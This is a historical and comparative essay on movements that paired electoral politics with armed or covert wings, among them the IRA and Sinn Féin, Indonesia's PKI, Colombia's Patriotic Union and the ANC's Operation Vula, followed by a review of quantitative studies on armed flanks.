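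In December 1993 the British and Irish governments gave republicans a reason to try politics without violence. Their Downing Street Declaration recognised the Irish people's right to self-determination, to be exercised through separate votes in north and south, and repeated that Northern Ireland would leave the United Kingdom only if most of its people agreed. The IRA stopped its campaign eight months later. But by December 1994 the British cabinet wanted substantial progress on decommissioning, the disposal of paramilitary weapons, before it would admit Sinn Féin to full talks. John Major's government had a shrinking majority and sometimes needed unionist votes. The IRA refused to give up weapons before a settlement, and in February 1996 it went back to bombing.

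Jonathan Powell, who later negotiated with republicans for Tony Blair, thought they wanted to shock the British government. The shock may not have achieved much. Sinn Féin entered the talks only after Blair's Labour Party won a large majority in May 1997 and the IRA called a new ceasefire. Blair told unionists that May that they could not leave Sinn Féin out if it met the conditions, because Dublin and the SDLP insisted on giving it a chance. The bombing may have convinced him that the issue was urgent, but Sinn Féin's allies and his own majority enabled him to act on it.

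IRA members who opposed the new ceasefire and the talks broke away late in 1997 and formed the Real IRA. In August 1998 its bomb in Omagh killed 29 people, and the revulsion made it far harder to argue for a return to war. The main IRA still had to prove it was keeping to its ceasefire. Earlier in 1998 the governments had briefly excluded Sinn Féin from the talks over two killings attributed to the IRA, according to New Humanist's *Why is the one-time party of the IRA winning popularity*.

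### Why the leaders changed course

Leahy argues that the leaders changed less than it seems, because they had always used the IRA to obtain negotiations. In July 1971 Ó Brádaigh, then Sinn Féin's president and a member of the IRA's seven-man ruling council, said he could not imagine driving the British army into the sea, but he thought it possible to force the authorities to the conference table. An IRA officer told British officials in 1972 that its leaders saw little prospect of unification but could use the demand for it as a bargaining counter. In October 1975 the go-between Brendan Duddy reported that the leaders would even consider an independent Northern Ireland, provided Britain first declared that it intended to leave. On this view, their public vows to fight until the British withdrew were meant to motivate recruits and avoid looking weak before talks.

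The documents are convincing evidence that the leaders did not expect a military victory. But several of the documents record people who were trying to persuade British officials that talks were worthwhile, and so had good reason to make the IRA sound flexible. The leaders' terms also changed between 1975, when they regarded a British declaration of intent to withdraw as essential, and 1998, when they signed an agreement without one.

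Other historians treat that retreat as central. According to Leahy, Frampton and others argue that the movement gave up its core demand and sued for peace because informers had deeply penetrated the IRA and Sinn Féin's vote had stagnated. Ed Moloney agrees about the informers and adds that Adams had secretly been working towards a compromise while the movement was still officially pursuing victory. A larger group, including Richard English, argues that neither the IRA nor the British army could win.

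The IRA's campaign looks more like a stalemate than a defeat. British intelligence did great damage in Belfast, but the IRA's small rural units were hard to infiltrate, and the organisation had not collapsed: in 1996, after seventeen months of ceasefire, it could still set off a huge bomb in London. But occasional spectacular attacks did not necessarily improve the terms on offer, and by the 1990s republicans had little reason to think that another ten years of bombing would get them a better deal.

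A third group of explanations holds that elections changed the movement. Dealing with other politicians and with public opinion taught republicans how violence hurt them politically, and electoral success gave their own politicians more authority. Malgrem (2021), in *Desynchronized Irish Republican Political Strategy*, argues that the IRA became subordinate to Sinn Féin once elections proved viable. O Dochartaigh, in *Political violence to party politics*, questions the common assumption that parties like Sinn Féin are mere fronts for armed groups. But cause and effect may run the other way, since leaders who already wanted a settlement would have been the keenest to contest elections.

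These accounts conflict less than their supporters' arguments suggest. Leahy himself says that Sinn Féin's limited vote forced the leaders to compromise more than they wished. Their long-standing aim of negotiating explains why they accepted an offer of talks, and the stalemate explains why they could not hold out for more. Elections explain why the ceasefires of the 1990s led to a settlement when the 1975 ceasefire had not. By the 1990s republicans had voters, so other parties had a reason to deal with them after the violence stopped.

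### A private army beside a party of government

The IRA did not disband in 1998. It began putting weapons out of use in October 2001, formally ended its campaign in July 2005 and completed decommissioning that September. Leahy calls the weapons an insurance policy. Republicans remembered what had happened after earlier ceasefires and wanted to see police reform, troop withdrawals and a working power-sharing government before they disarmed. Force had become a hedge against the failure of the agreement, and an unusually public one, because the IRA wanted opponents to know that it could return to violence.

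Some historians think republicans kept their weapons mainly to extract further concessions. Blair recalled SDLP politicians complaining, "If we had weapons you'd treat us more seriously." Leahy replies that Sinn Féin's demands had hardly changed since 1994, so it was not adding new ones in exchange for disarmament, and that its influence came from its votes and from the SDLP's refusal to govern without it. Leahy is persuasive about what Sinn Féin demanded, but the weapons may still have affected how quickly ministers attended to those demands. This is hard to check because officials' papers up to 2005 are not yet fully open.

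Keeping the organisation together also reduced the danger of another split. Blair says Adams and Martin McGuinness, Sinn Féin's chief negotiator, feared one throughout the early years of peace. Neumann (2005) set out two interpretations of the IRA's continuing paramilitary activity, that it contradicted the aims of the peace process and that it served the interests of the agreement's supporters. Both could be true, because the IRA might restrain its own dissidents while frightening everybody else.

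The political damage from violence became clear in the winter of 2004–05. Power-sharing had been suspended since October 2002, and the hardline Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), by then the largest unionist party, demanded complete disarmament before it would govern with Sinn Féin. In early December 2004 the two parties came close to a deal. Later that month robbers stole about £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, and the police blamed the IRA, which denied it. On 30 January 2005 a group of men fatally stabbed Robert McCartney after an argument in a Belfast bar. His family accused IRA members of killing him and intimidating witnesses. The IRA added to the damage by publicly offering to shoot those responsible.

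McCartney's sisters came from a republican district and had supported Sinn Féin, so the party could not dismiss them as enemies. They campaigned across Ireland and went to the White House for St Patrick's Day, when Adams was not invited. Leaders in Dublin, London and Washington who had defended Sinn Féin's place in the peace process now demanded that the IRA disband.

Voters were more forgiving. In a January 2005 poll in the Republic, reported by An Phoblacht, 47% of people thought the IRA had robbed the bank and 19% thought it had not. Satisfaction with Adams had fallen nine points to 42%, but support for Sinn Féin had slipped only one point, to 11%. *Five seats for Sinn Féin* (Smyth, 2005) reported that the party won five parliamentary seats and 126 council seats in Northern Ireland that May. It did better than in the equivalent elections of 2001, though the McCartney killing may have limited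 its gains.

The damage fell mainly on the party's access to office, which depended on other politicians. Sinn Féin had lost council seats in 1989 because it still had an armed wing, and in 2005 it risked being kept out of government for the same reason. By then the IRA was also much less useful to the party, which had gained more from votes and negotiations than a renewed campaign was likely to bring. Leahy believes that the IRA would have finished disarming anyway, since police reform and troop withdrawals were under way, and that the scandals only hastened it. The timing makes it hard to judge whether he is right. The DUP entered government with Sinn Féin in May 2007, after Sinn Féin had also agreed to support the reformed police.

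### What the strategy won

The Good Friday Agreement gave republicans early release for prisoners, reform of the police, guaranteed power-sharing, a council of ministers from north and south, and a lawful route to a united Ireland. It did not give them a British withdrawal or a vote counted across the island as a whole. White (2007), in *From Gunmen to Politicians*, treats the case as a middle ground between total failure and total victory. That seems a fair description of the outcome, but it leaves open whether the violence was needed to reach it. Power-sharing and a council linking north and south had been part of the Sunningdale Agreement of 1973, which the IRA opposed and a unionist strike destroyed the next year.

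Leahy emphasises that Britain had never before formally accepted Irish self-determination alongside northern consent. English replies, in Leahy's account, that this changed little in practice because a northern majority could still refuse unity. If English is right, republicans had by 1998 obtained little more than the SDLP had sought peacefully, after a campaign in which the IRA killed about 1,700 people. But the SDLP had failed to secure those terms on its own, and some unionists and British ministers may have accepted them only because the settlement would end the war.

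Sinn Féin did far better than the republican cause. Staunton (2022) noted that the party had been in government in Northern Ireland for most of the time since 2007. In 2022 it won the most seats in the Assembly, and in February 2024 Michelle O'Neill became the first nationalist to serve as first minister. In the Republic, Haverty recounts in *The armalite and the ballot box*, it won the most first-preference votes in the 2020 general election. The older parties kept it out of office then and again after the November 2024 election. Village (2024) described Adams's IRA past as an obstacle with southern voters and an electoral asset in the north.

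A briefing by the Northern Ireland Assembly Research and Information Service (2026) lists Sinn Féin first among Northern Ireland's five main parties. The party began 2026 as the largest in the Assembly and the main opposition in Dublin. Northern Ireland was still part of the United Kingdom, and no government had called the vote on Irish unity that the agreement allows.

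## Exposure of a hidden or armed wing: Indonesia, Colombia and South Africa

The IRA's violence harmed Sinn Féin mainly by losing it votes and access to office. Elsewhere, people who worked openly for a movement have been killed because of an armed or secret organisation that many of them knew nothing about. This happened on an enormous scale in Indonesia after October 1965, and over more than two decades in Colombia. In South Africa, police uncovered a secret network of the African National Congress (ANC) in July 1990, while the ANC was negotiating with the government, but the next round of talks began on schedule.

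### A mass party and its secret bureau

By 1965 the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI) had about three million members and was the largest party in the country. On 23 May it filled a Jakarta stadium for its 45th anniversary, with more than 100,000 people in the streets outside. President Sukarno gave an admiring speech.

The party had much less power than these crowds suggested. Roosa (2008), in *Dalih Pembunuhan Massal*, the Indonesian edition of his *Pretext for Mass Murder*, describes how Sukarno balanced the PKI against the army. Sukarno had dissolved the elected parliament and held no further elections, which suited anti-communists because most observers expected the PKI to win the next one. The few communists in his cabinet had little authority. The party had no armed wing, while the army had more than 300,000 soldiers.

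The PKI worked covertly through its Special Bureau, which had cultivated sympathetic officers and collected information from them since the early 1950s. By 1965 a man known as Sjam ran it. He reported directly to the party's chairman, D. N. Aidit, rather than through the politburo, the party's leading committee, according to The Jakarta Post (2015).

In mid-1965 rumours spread that a "Council of Generals" under the army's commander, Ahmad Yani, was planning to overthrow Sukarno. Sjam told Aidit that his contacts confirmed them. Aidit could wait for the coup and then resist it, or act before it happened. If he waited, the whole country would see that the generals were the aggressors, but they would probably attack the PKI at once, and its members had no weapons. He decided the party had to strike first.

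### The 30 September Movement

Aidit, Sjam and a few officers planned to kidnap seven generals and set up revolutionary councils around the country, which would demonstrate popular support and press Sukarno to change his cabinet. Kidnapping had a respectable history in Indonesian politics. In August 1945 young nationalists had seized Sukarno himself to make him declare independence, and released him unharmed. The plotters of 1965 wanted their action to look like the work of patriotic officers, not of the PKI, so they named Lieutenant Colonel Untung of the palace guard as its commander. They had no tanks and were relying on Sukarno's approval to prevent a counterattack.

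In the early hours of 1 October, soldiers of the 30 September Movement killed six generals and a lieutenant. A seventh general they had targeted, Abdul Haris Nasution, escaped. Sukarno did not endorse the movement. Major General Suharto, whom the plotters had expected to stay passive, took command of the army and regained control of central Jakarta by evening. His troops captured the movement's base at Halim airfield the next morning.

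Roosa thinks the movement collapsed so quickly because nobody was in charge. Aidit was responsible for the civilians and the officers for the soldiers, and only Sjam dealt with both. Aidit went ahead because he thought the officers were ready, and they went ahead because they thought he wanted them to. Brigadier General Supardjo, who joined a few days beforehand, found the plan illogical but assumed that the party had thought it through. Secrecy made the confusion worse, since many participants did not learn the date or their tasks until the last minute.

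The army blamed the entire PKI. Over the following months, soldiers and civilian militias killed party members, members of affiliated organisations and suspected sympathisers. Nobody kept a reliable count. Most historians estimate that 500,000 to one million people died, though other figures range from 78,000, from an early official inquiry, to three million. The army imprisoned hundreds of thousands more, most of whom never had a trial. It shot Aidit and three other leading politburo members without trial.

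### Who in the party knew

The fifth of those leaders, Sudisman, did face a court. In his 1967 trial speech, *Analysis of Responsibility*, published in English in 1975, he admitted taking part in the movement "as an individual" and accepted responsibility for the hundreds of thousands who had died because it failed. He did not ask the court to spare his life, so he had little reason to minimise his own part, but he may still have wanted to protect the party's reputation by denying that it had made the decision.

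Roosa holds Aidit and Sjam responsible rather than the party's leadership as a whole. Aidit usually called three or four politburo meetings a month but called none in September. He briefed the leaders he needed, such as the head of the Jakarta party, who supplied volunteers. In late August he told senior colleagues that progressive officers were going to act, and word spread that members should wait for this. Several leaders therefore knew that some action was coming, but very few knew the plan.

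Other scholars have doubted that the PKI's leaders were in control. Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2007) summarises the rival theories. Benedict Anderson and Harold Crouch thought that military officers had played the dominant role, while W. F. Wertheim suspected that Sjam was an army agent inside the party. Roosa rejects Anderson and Crouch's theory because Supardjo, in an account written after the failure, treated Sjam as the movement's main leader. He rejects Wertheim's because former PKI leaders remembered Sjam as Aidit's loyal subordinate. Supardjo's account is good evidence, since he was with the leaders on the day of the action and was trying to work out why they had failed. The memories of Sjam are weaker evidence, because a capable double agent would also have seemed loyal.

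In *Professional Blindness and Missing the Mark* (Rozenberg Quarterly), Holtzappel argues from trial records that Roosa left out important testimony. One plotter, Major Sujono, admitted in court that Sjam and the others knew they had no solid evidence that a Council of Generals existed. Roosa also concludes that they relied on rumour, so the omission does not undermine his account of the plan. But Sujono's testimony makes Sjam look worse, because Sjam had told Aidit that the threat was real. Holtzappel also found nothing in the records of Untung's trial about Aidit helping to draft the movement's first decree. That is a good reason not to assume that Aidit directed everything, although the court never asked whether he helped with the decree.

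None of these theories implicates the ordinary members, but the government did. In a 1968 handbook for officials, a state defence institute claimed that every PKI member could count as involved, because citizens had a duty to report a planned crime and because the leaders' decisions bound everyone in the party. Roosa points out that three million people could hardly have known about a plot that the army's own intelligence service had missed. The second argument doesn't depend on what members knew, so it would make them guilty of any crime a leader committed, including one the leader had carefully hidden.

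### The pretext

Indonesian governments had not treated parties this way before. When leaders of two other parties supported regional rebellions in the late 1950s, Sukarno banned the parties but did not imprison or kill people simply for belonging to them. He also pardoned most of the armed Islamist rebels of Darul Islam.

In 1965 the army's leaders wanted to destroy the PKI and were waiting for an excuse. That summer Yani told an American adviser that the army would wipe the communists out if there was a clash. Western officials had already discussed how useful it would be if the party attempted a coup too early. A British diplomat suggested encouraging one while Sukarno was still alive, and New Zealand's high commissioner in London replied in December 1964 that this might suit the West best, provided the coup failed.

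Senior army officers met on 5 October and agreed to crush the whole PKI, but two days later the CIA's Jakarta station was still worried that the army might punish only those directly involved in killing the generals. The United States then helped with radios, money and a list of several thousand PKI members. Army-controlled newspapers claimed that the killers had tortured and mutilated the generals, although the army's own doctors had found only gunshot and bayonet wounds and no mutilation. Suharto kept Sukarno as a figurehead until March 1967 and then replaced him.

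Many people wanted to destroy the PKI before the plot, but the generals did not think they could attack a party under Sukarno's protection without a good reason. In March 1965 the American ambassador, Howard Jones, doubted that the PKI would give them one, because he thought it was doing too well by cooperating with Sukarno. According to The Jakarta Post (2017), Hasan, a commentator on Roosa's book, argued that the party was finished whatever it did, because it had become the "common enemy" of several groups. He may be right that a confrontation would have come once Sukarno was gone, but by then the party might have had better allies or at least some warning.

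Bunk's *The Truth About the Killing Fields*, a review of three later histories, concludes that the PKI's leaders and the army both wanted power and were using Sukarno as cover. The leaders were therefore not simply victims of a trap, and their ambition helps to explain why Aidit took such a risk. But it has no bearing on the guilt of a villager who had joined the party's peasant union.

### A party founded by guerrillas who kept their weapons

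The PKI's connection to the plot came out only when the plot failed, whereas the origins of Colombia's Patriotic Union (UP) were public knowledge. The UP grew out of peace talks between the government and the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a communist guerrilla army, and was founded on 28 May 1985. The FARC had agreed to a ceasefire but kept its weapons.

This fitted a doctrine that Colombian communists called "the combination of all forms of struggle", in which strikes, elections and guerrilla war would all serve the same revolution. The Communist Party provided the UP's core and much of its direction, according to People's World's *Court says Colombian state exterminated left-wing Patriotic Union*. The UP also attracted trade unionists, local politicians and others who had never been guerrillas. Through the UP, the FARC's commanders could try lawful politics while keeping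 the means to return to war, and they returned to war when the ceasefire broke down.

The UP's first presidential candidate, Jaime Pardo Leal, came third in 1986. Gunmen murdered him in October 1987. His successor, Bernardo Jaramillo, was murdered in March 1990 while running for president, even though he had publicly distanced the party from guerrilla violence. Most of the victims were much less prominent, and the killing continued for years after the party had stopped being a serious electoral threat.

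The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a court Colombia created under its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, counted 5,733 people killed or forcibly disappeared in attacks on the Patriotic Union (UP) between 1984 and 2016, according to JEP Visible's *La JEP estableció que 5.733 personas fueron asesinadas o desaparecidas en ataques*. Of these, 538 did not belong to the UP. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states in the Americas, recognised more than 6,000 victims, but that total includes survivors. Colombia Reports gives the court's breakdown.

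| | JEP | Inter-American Court |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 4,616 | 3,170 |
| Forcibly disappeared | 1,117 | 521 |
| Forcibly displaced | 2,217 | 1,596 |

The two totals measure different things, although they look similar. The Inter-American Court's figure for people killed or disappeared is 3,691, about two-thirds of the JEP's.

The violence peaked in 1988, 1996–97 and 2001–02. The Inter-American Court decided the case in July 2022 and published its judgment on 30 January 2023. Its statement, *Colombia Is Responsible for the Elimination of the Patriotic Union Political Party* (2023), describes an alliance of paramilitary groups, traditional politicians, businesses and parts of the armed forces. State agents took part in some attacks and tolerated others, officials publicly vilified the party, and the authorities rarely investigated properly. The state also withdrew the UP's legal status,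 which the country's highest administrative court later restored.

Colombia's government publicly acknowledged responsibility in November 2025, according to *Justicia, dignidad y memoria* (2025), a bulletin from Corporación Reiniciar, which represents victims. On 9 December the JEP classed the attack on the UP as genocide and charged five retired officers, including two generals, over crimes in the Urabá region. Reiniciar's *Camino al Andar* (2025) reports that the judges found senior commanders had deliberately ignored public complaints about paramilitaries working with soldiers. The five officers had thirty working days to accept or reject the charges.

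### Explaining the killings without excusing them

People who defend or play down the killings often point to the FARC's weapons. They may mean that the UP's link to the FARC helps explain why the killers chose the party, or that it made the party's members legitimate targets. The first claim is about causes and could be true even though the second is false.

The link does seem to have mattered, because it allowed soldiers and politicians to describe an elected councillor as part of the "internal enemy". The UP also did especially well where the FARC was already strong, so its gains there could look like guerrilla gains. But the link is not a complete explanation. The Inter-American Court found that the alliance formed to stop the UP's rapid political rise. Colombian prosecutors similarly described in 2014 a plan by politicians, security agents, drug traffickers and paramilitaries to keep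 left-wing movements from gaining power (Colombia One). On that view, the UP was targeted because it was winning votes, and its link to an armed group was used to justify the attacks.

Another guerrilla group, the M-19, offers a rough comparison. It disarmed in March 1990, but this did not guarantee its members' safety, and a gunman killed its presidential candidate, Carlos Pizarro, the following month. Still, the M-19's party survived, won 19 of the 70 elected seats in a constitutional assembly that December, and never suffered killings on the UP's scale. The two parties differed in many ways, so this does not show that disarmament would have saved the UP.

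Even if the link to an armed group helps explain the killings, it does not justify them. A trade unionist who ran for the town council did not lose her right to life because guerrilla commanders stayed armed, and the state had a duty to protect her. The FARC's leaders may also deserve criticism for exposing civilians to danger while they stayed in the mountains with an army to protect them. That does not make the people who ordered or carried out the killings any less guilty.

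### The ANC's insurance policy

South Africa's white government banned the ANC in 1960, and the next year the ANC began a sabotage campaign through a new armed wing. The authorities responded with detention without trial, life sentences for Nelson Mandela and other leaders, and so many arrests and banning orders that an allied trade union federation, which was still legal, almost stopped functioning inside the country. The armed campaign had led the state to punish a legal organization, much as later happened in Colombia, though with far fewer deaths in South Africa.

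By the mid-1980s ANC leaders in exile were considering both revolution and a negotiated settlement. They thought each might help the other, since unrest could push the government into talks, and talks could give organisers more legal freedom. According to the Nelson Mandela Foundation's *The Road to Vula, July 1985*, this proved hard in practice. In 1986 the exiled leaders approved Operation Vula, which would secretly place senior leaders inside South Africa, stockpile weapons and connect the leaders in exile with those at home and in prison. Its operatives sent coded messages to London by playing tape recordings over public telephones. Hardly anyone inside the ANC knew of the operation.

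In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC and its ally, the South African Communist Party (SACP), and released Mandela. South African History Online explains that Vula continued because its leaders had no guarantee that the government would negotiate seriously. One of them, Siphiwe Nyanda, stayed underground in the country. Mac Maharaj and Ronnie Kasrils slipped out and came back openly, so that nobody would suspect they had been there before. Kasrils later called the network "an insurance policy" in case the talks failed, which makes it an unusually clear example of a hedge.

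The police discovered Vula in July. Security officers in Durban killed two operatives, Charles Ndaba and Mbuso Shabalala. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, whose report SABC republishes, later investigated the deaths. Police detained about forty people, including Nyanda and Maharaj. Police documents listed fourteen safe houses, and computer disks from Vula's safe houses described plans to bring weapons into the country. Newspapers friendly to the government described a 4,000-page plan for an insurrection if negotiations broke down. On 26 July De Klerk summoned Mandela to an emergency meeting. Los Angeles Times' *Mandela Summoned Over Alleged Plot* (1990) reported that the controversy was threatening the peace process, with the next talks due on 6 August.

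Mandela had denied the day before that there was a secret plot, though he admitted that some operatives were still following old instructions. In *Long Walk to Freedom*, he recalls being surprised by what De Klerk read to him because he knew nothing about it. Joe Slovo, the SACP's leader, told him that De Klerk had quoted the documents out of context and that Vula was no longer active. Slovo's assurance is hard to reconcile with Kasrils's description of the network as current insurance. Mandela's surprise is also a little puzzling, since one of Vula's purposes was to communicate with leaders in prison. He may have known about the messages but not about the alleged plan for an insurrection.

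### Why the talks survived

De Klerk had already taken a great political risk by legalising the ANC. He wanted an end to international sanctions and to the unrest in the townships, and no other black organisation could deliver a settlement that most South Africans would accept. The ANC's support was not tested in a national election until April 1994, when it won almost 63% of the vote in the first one open to all races, but its importance was already obvious in 1990. If De Klerk had ended the talks, he would still have faced sanctions and unrest, and he would have had nobody to negotiate with.

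The government tried to use the discovery. Mandela believed it wanted to separate the ANC from the communists and keep Slovo out of the negotiations. A few days before the SACP's first legal rally in forty years, the police detained Maharaj, the rally's chief organiser. But the government was trying to improve its bargaining position, so its efforts depended on the negotiations continuing.

Vula's exposure also revealed less than it might have, because the ANC had never hidden its armed wing and had not yet agreed to stop fighting. White South Africans did learn that it was keeping a secret force in reserve during the talks, which embarrassed Mandela.

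On 6 August the two sides signed the Pretoria Minute, in which the ANC suspended armed action and the government set dates for releasing political prisoners and granting amnesty to exiles. Slovo, whom the government had wanted to exclude, had suggested the suspension in July. The suspension gave De Klerk something to show white voters who thought the ANC was negotiating in bad faith. But journalists had expected a ceasefire from the Pretoria meeting before the arrests became public, so the discovery of Vula probably did not produce the concession. The ANC kept its armed wing, and a working group spent months arguing over what the suspension covered.

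The operatives suffered more than the movement did. The police killed two of them, and those arrested spent time in detention before the government indemnified them from prosecution. Maharaj gave up his leadership posts in both organisations that December, though an SACP spokesman told the Mail & Guardian (1990) that he had warned colleagues before his arrest that he would do so.

### Settlement, pretext and collective punishment

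The clearest difference between Jakarta in 1965 and Pretoria in 1990 is what the opponent wanted. Suharto and his colleagues wanted to be rid of the PKI, and the plot gave them an excuse. De Klerk wanted an agreement, so he had reason to treat a real conspiracy as an obstacle to overcome. South Africa's earlier history supports this, because in the 1960s a government with no interest in a settlement used the ANC's much smaller armed campaign to justify crushing the organisation. The Bolsheviks also survived their failed July rising, and the Nazis survived the Boxheim papers, partly because the Russian authorities were too weak to finish suppressing the Bolsheviks and the German authorities wanted Nazi cooperation.

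But an opponent's aims can change quickly, and a movement may misjudge them. Aidit wrongly thought he could count on Sukarno and that Suharto would stay passive. In Colombia, the movement faced several opponents with different aims. One president negotiated with the FARC while soldiers and local politicians who rejected the talks helped destroy the party that came out of them. A movement's local councillors may therefore be killed even when the president is negotiating sincerely.

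Opponents must also be able to tell members of one track from members of the other, and be willing to act on the difference. In South Africa, the police could use captured files to identify the people who worked for Vula. In Indonesia, the army made no serious attempt to separate the plotters from the rest of the party, because it had decided that membership was enough to justify punishment. In Colombia, paramilitaries could find a UP candidate at a public meeting more easily than they could reach a guerrilla commander guarded by armed men in the mountains. People on the legal track have to use their own names and appear in public, so they are the easiest to punish for what the armed track does.

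The simple formula for cross-track damage also leaves out who bears the punishment. The people who ran Vula took most of the risk themselves, and two of them died as a result. Aidit also died as a result of his plan, but he had endangered three million others without asking them. He had kept the plan from most of them, so they could not object to it or prepare for its failure.

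## What studies of many movements found

The Bolsheviks, the Nazis and Sinn Féin are among the best-documented movements to have combined lawful politics with force, and all three entered government. Historians study the PKI and the UP largely because so many of their members were killed. Movements that tried both methods, won a few council seats and faded away get far less attention.

Suppose 100 movements combine legal politics with force or subversion, and 10 take power. If historians write about all 10 winners but only 10 of the 90 losers, a reader will conclude that the strategy works half the time, when it works one time in ten. The strategy can also look worse than it is if massacres are studied more than quiet failures.

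Even with a fairer choice of cases, comparisons could mislead, because movements often take up a second track in response to circumstances that also affect whether they win. In 1917 the Russian government's loss of authority over its soldiers allowed the Bolsheviks to build an armed following and left few troops to stop them. In South Africa a government determined to crush its opponents drove the ANC to sabotage and then crushed the ANC. Much of the difference between these outcomes came from the strength of the governments, so a comparison of the two could wrongly attribute both the victory and the defeat to the use of arms.

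Researchers can reduce the first problem by counting every movement they can find, but can only partly solve the second, by comparing movements that faced similar conditions.

### How many armed groups run for parliament

Matanock counted 752 militant groups active in 109 countries between 1970 and 2010. She included any non-state group that used illegal violence for a political aim, so her count includes hundreds of groups too small for the standard lists of civil wars. Her team checked whether each group ran in national legislative elections while it was fighting or in the ten years afterwards.

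Only 102 of the groups, or 14%, ever participated, and most of those had stopped fighting first. Groups began "peaceful" participation, which follows a peace agreement, 54 times, all in 1989 or later. They began "won" participation, which follows defeating the government or gaining a state of their own, 31 times. They began "violent" participation, which happens without a peace agreement, 24 times. This last type involved 21 groups, under 3% of all the groups, including the PIRA and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

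That low figure doesn't show that the strategy fails. Some groups fought governments that held no meaningful elections or would have banned their party, and others were too weak to run a national campaign.

The figure also undercounts groups with some kind of legal track. A group counts only if it, or a party openly tied to it, ran at least one candidate for the national legislature or, in a few places, the highest regional assembly. Matanock left out local and presidential elections, independent candidates and covert support for other parties' politicians, and she warns other researchers not to assume that a group missing from her list stayed out of politics. Some election records list only the parties that won seats, and her team may have missed violence in countries with little press coverage. Hidden organisations are the hardest to identify. The PKI's Special Bureau, for example, attacked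 nobody for most of its existence, so it would not have met her definition of a militant group until 1965.

Matanock did not record how many votes these parties won or whether the groups achieved their aims. She did find that peace lasted longer after civil wars where former militants had taken part in elections, but those groups had given up fighting. She says nearly all the research on groups that run in elections while still fighting consists of case studies, with Lindsay Heger's *Votes and violence* (2015) a recent exception. In a later summary of the field, Matanock says that armed groups taking part in elections may use less violence. Gerry Adams's 1989 appeal to the IRA would fit that pattern.

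### Do unarmed campaigns gain from an armed flank?

Chenoweth and Schock did measure success, though for a different kind of movement. They studied 106 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, drawn from the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) dataset. All of the campaigns relied overwhelmingly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and protests, and all sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or create a new state. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved all its demands within a year of its peak, probably as a result of its own efforts. They counted partial success as failure.

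| Armed flank | Campaigns | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Any | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| Inside the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Outside the movement | 19 | 10 (53%) |

Campaigns with an armed flank did worse, but the difference could easily be chance. If flanks made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 60% and 46% would still appear about one time in seven. A gap as large as the one for flanks inside the movement would appear about one time in eleven, which still misses the threshold most researchers use. That gap also did not hold up when Chenoweth and Schock ran ten regressions that allowed, in various combinations, for democracy, state capacity, population and other factors. The estimated effect of a flank was negative in all ten but never clearly different from zero.

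Chenoweth and Schock found stronger evidence that campaigns with armed flanks have fewer participants. In countries of the same size, campaigns with a flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, and campaigns without one had about 100,000. Participation was also the best predictor of success. Once they controlled for it, the estimated reduction in the chance of success associated with a flank fell from about 15 percentage points to 3, although they had participation figures for only 80 of the campaigns.

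Violence may explain this pattern by keeping people at home. But campaigns that were already small may have been the most likely to take up arms, and Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Repression could also have both shrunk the crowds and persuaded some of those who remained to fight.

### Four campaigns beside armed groups

Chenoweth and Schock compared four campaigns in detail to see how flanks help or harm them. In the Philippines, communist guerrillas had been fighting since 1969, and mass protests against President Ferdinand Marcos began in 1983. Wealthy Filipinos and the United States government feared the guerrillas, which made the unarmed opposition more attractive to them. The guerrillas also gave Marcos an excuse for repression. Chenoweth and Schock think the two effects may have cancelled out, and they attribute Marcos's fall in 1986 to millions of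 people refusing to obey him.

In Burma in 1988, huge crowds demonstrated against the military government while ethnic and communist rebels fought in the border areas. The government cited the rebels to justify shooting the demonstrators. Unlike Marcos, the government had no powerful foreign ally that might switch sides. Some students then fled to join the rebels, which further weakened the unarmed movement. Chenoweth and Schock judge that the insurgencies slightly harmed the campaign.

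South Africa provides the other two campaigns, and in both the violence came from within the movement. Chenoweth and Schock find strong harm and no benefit from violence in the campaign of 1952 to 1961. Riots in late 1952 gave the government grounds for harsher laws, even though the organisers of a peaceful campaign against apartheid laws condemned the riots. Later, the ANC's turn to sabotage brought mass arrests. Chenoweth and Schock probably attribute too much of the harm to violence, because by the time the ANC took up arms, police had already killed 69 people at a peaceful protest in Sharpeville and the government had banned the organisation.

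Chenoweth and Schock find that the ANC's armed struggle gave the unarmed movement a weak benefit from 1983 to 1994. The ANC's attacks were never a military threat, but they raised morale, and its underground networks passed resources to unarmed activists in the townships. The ANC also mostly avoided attacking white civilians, which helped the movement keep its support abroad. Still, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions did much more to make the government negotiate. They conclude that unarmed campaigns often succeed despite armed flanks but seldom because of them.

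### When fringe violence brings concessions

Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used a later version of the same data and looked at what happened during campaigns as well as how they ended. A radical flank made repression more likely and more severe, and fewer people turned out after the repression. Yet campaigns with a flank did not necessarily make less progress overall, so something must have offset the damage in at least some of them.

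A government facing terrorism may make concessions to peaceful leaders to isolate the terrorists. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, argue that it will do so only if it believes those leaders can stop their supporters from drifting towards violence. Leaders can make that believable if their movement has a clear chain of command, but usually not if it is a loose collection of groups.

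They tested this on mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, treating each year of a campaign as a separate observation. A year counted as having systematic terrorism if groups with the same broad goals carried out at least three attacks. Campaigns made substantial gains, which ranged from the start of negotiations or a change of policy to complete victory, in 46% of the years with terrorism and 36% of those without. Central leadership by itself made even less difference, with gains in 40% of years against 37%.

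The results imply that if a centrally led campaign would otherwise have a 20% chance of substantial gains in a given year, terrorism by a fringe group would raise it to about 83%. The estimate has a wide margin of error and rests on 236 campaign-years, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. For campaigns without central leadership, terrorism had almost no effect. Neither riots nor violent flanks in general had an effect like that of terrorism. Belgioioso and colleagues think this is because organised terrorism is a more credible warning of a wider war.

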